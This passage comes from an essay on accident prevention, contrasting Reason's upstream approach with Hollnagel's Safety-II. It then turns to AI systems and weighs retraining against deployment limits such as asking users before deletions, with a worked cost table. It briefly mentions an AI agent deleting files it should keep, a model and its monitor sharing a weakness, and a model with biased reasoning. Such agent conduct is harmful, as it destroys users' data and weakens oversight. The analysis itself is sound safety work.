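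Kroll and colleagues likewise want designers to remove hazards altogether where they can, which reduces the need to control them later. They quote a 1915 rule for factory machines that a worker should be physically unable to start a dangerous step before taking the necessary precaution. A press that cannot close until the guard is down follows this rule. This design is an upstream measure, but it targets one particular unsafe act, which Reason might have called a token. When someone could lose a hand through a single act, it makes sense for the designer to deal with that act directly.

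### People who prevent accidents

Hollnagel and Dekker object to treating front-line workers mainly as a source of error. Read and colleagues describe Hollnagel's distinction between Safety-I (preventing accidents) and Safety-II (understanding how ordinary work usually goes well). Workers resolve conflicts between goals, fill gaps in the plan and notice one another's mistakes. Woods and Cook write that this work blocks paths that might have led to an accident. These successes don't produce accident reports, so a count of root causes leaves them out.

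As with automation, the number of accidents depends on how often something goes wrong and how often people fail to correct it. Suppose a plant has 1,000 dangerous situations a year and its staff correct 99 per cent of them, leaving ten accidents. Head office then introduces stricter procedures, which reduce the dangerous situations to 700 but leave staff less room to improvise. Staff now correct only 98 per cent, and accidents rise to 14. Improving the staff's success rate from 99 to 99.5 per cent would instead have halved the accidents without changing anything upstream.

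Reason considered these workers in his 1990 paper, which ends with research by Todd La Porte's group at Berkeley on organisations that do dangerous work with very few disasters. When an air traffic controller has too many aircraft on the screen, colleagues gather round and silently point to possible conflicts, then leave when the load eases. At busy times, authority passes from the most senior person to the one with the right skills. In 2000 Reason called this ability to adapt one of a system's most important safeguards.

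Yet Reason concludes his 1990 argument with a choice between removing latent conditions and preventing active failures, which leaves out helping people to recover. As his defenders could point out, recovery also depends on upstream decisions, such as hiring enough controllers for a few to be free to help. But almost everything in an organisation depends on some earlier decision. If "working upstream" includes giving front-line staff more time, information and authority, then Hollnagel and Reason largely agree, but the phrase is no longer much help to a manager deciding where to spend money.

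### Where to act on an AI system

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, advise AI researchers to build in safety early. They cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. They write that adding safety features late usually costs more and is sometimes impossible. The designers of many early internet protocols gave little thought to security, and people still deal with the resulting problems.

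The 75 per cent is a share of decisions, not of risk, and the report was about buying aircraft. Moving the engines on a finished aircraft is hardly practical. An AI developer can change an agent's instructions or remove its access to a database in an afternoon, although changing what the agent learned in training takes much longer. An early decision therefore matters more when it is harder to reverse.

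Hendrycks and Mazeika also advise researchers to weigh how important a problem is, how few people are working on it, and how much progress more work would bring. These criteria can favour a safety measure at any stage. If a company has 50 people improving training data and nobody checking that an agent's stop command works, one more person would probably achieve more by testing the command.

Correcting the data, the objective or the training makes most sense when a flaw affects many users and is hard to see in any single case. For example, a doctor who looked at one patient's score from the healthcare model that predicted costs could not tell that the model's scores understated how ill Black patients were as a group. The manufacturer could correct the measure once for every hospital. Training is also the better place to act when harm comes too quickly for a person to intervene, or when the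 model and its monitor share a weakness.

Limits on a system in use are better when someone needs protection immediately, or when nobody knows where in training the problem began. Anthropic could not find a single source for the biased reasoning of its Mythos 5 model, but it could still require a check that test machines were offline. Limits also suit a weakness that matters only in some places. The hospital that took 40 per cent of its chest X-rays with portable machines could not retrain the model it had bought, but it could send the portable images to radiologists and use the model for the rest. This would cut the model's error rate from 23 to 5 per cent, but radiologists would have to read two images in every five.

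In many cases either kind of measure would help, and the choice depends on what each costs for the risk it removes:

cost per incident prevented = cost of the measure / number of incidents it prevents

Suppose that once in every 10,000 runs, an AI agent deletes a file it should have kept. Retraining the agent would cost £600,000 and prevent 80 per cent of these incidents. The developer could instead make the agent ask the user before it deletes anything. That would cost £20,000 to build and prevent 60 per cent. The agent would ask in one run out of 100, and each request would take £1 worth of the user's time. The table gives the cost per incident prevented in the first year.

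| Measure | 12 million runs a year | 120 million runs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | £625 | £63 |
| Ask before deleting | £194 | £169 |

Asking costs less than retraining for the smaller service but more for the larger one, and the two cost the same at about 43 million runs a year. The cost of asking grows with every run, while the cost of retraining stays the same however many people use the agent. Each measure's position, upstream or downstream, is the same in both columns, so position alone cannot explain why the ranking changes.

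The developer may want to do both. If the smaller service already asks before deleting, 480 incidents a year remain. Retraining would prevent 384 of them at about £1,560 each, assuming it works as well on these incidents as on the ones that asking prevents. That is worth paying if the average lost file costs its owner more than £1,560. Retraining would clearly be worth the money for an agent that controlled a chemical plant, where one incident could kill someone.

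These figures include the users' time, which a developer might leave out. The developer pays only the £20,000, or £28 for each incident prevented at the smaller service and less than £3 at the larger one. Asking is therefore always cheaper for the developer, even where retraining would cost less overall. Users who see many harmless requests may also start to approve requests without reading them, and asking would then prevent fewer than 60 per cent of the incidents.

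Nobody is likely to know in advance that retraining will prevent 80 per cent of them either. If the true figure is between 20 and 90 per cent, each incident prevented at the smaller service would cost between about £560 and £2,500. The developer could start asking users now, retrain a small version of the model, and count how often each version deletes the wrong file before paying for full retraining.
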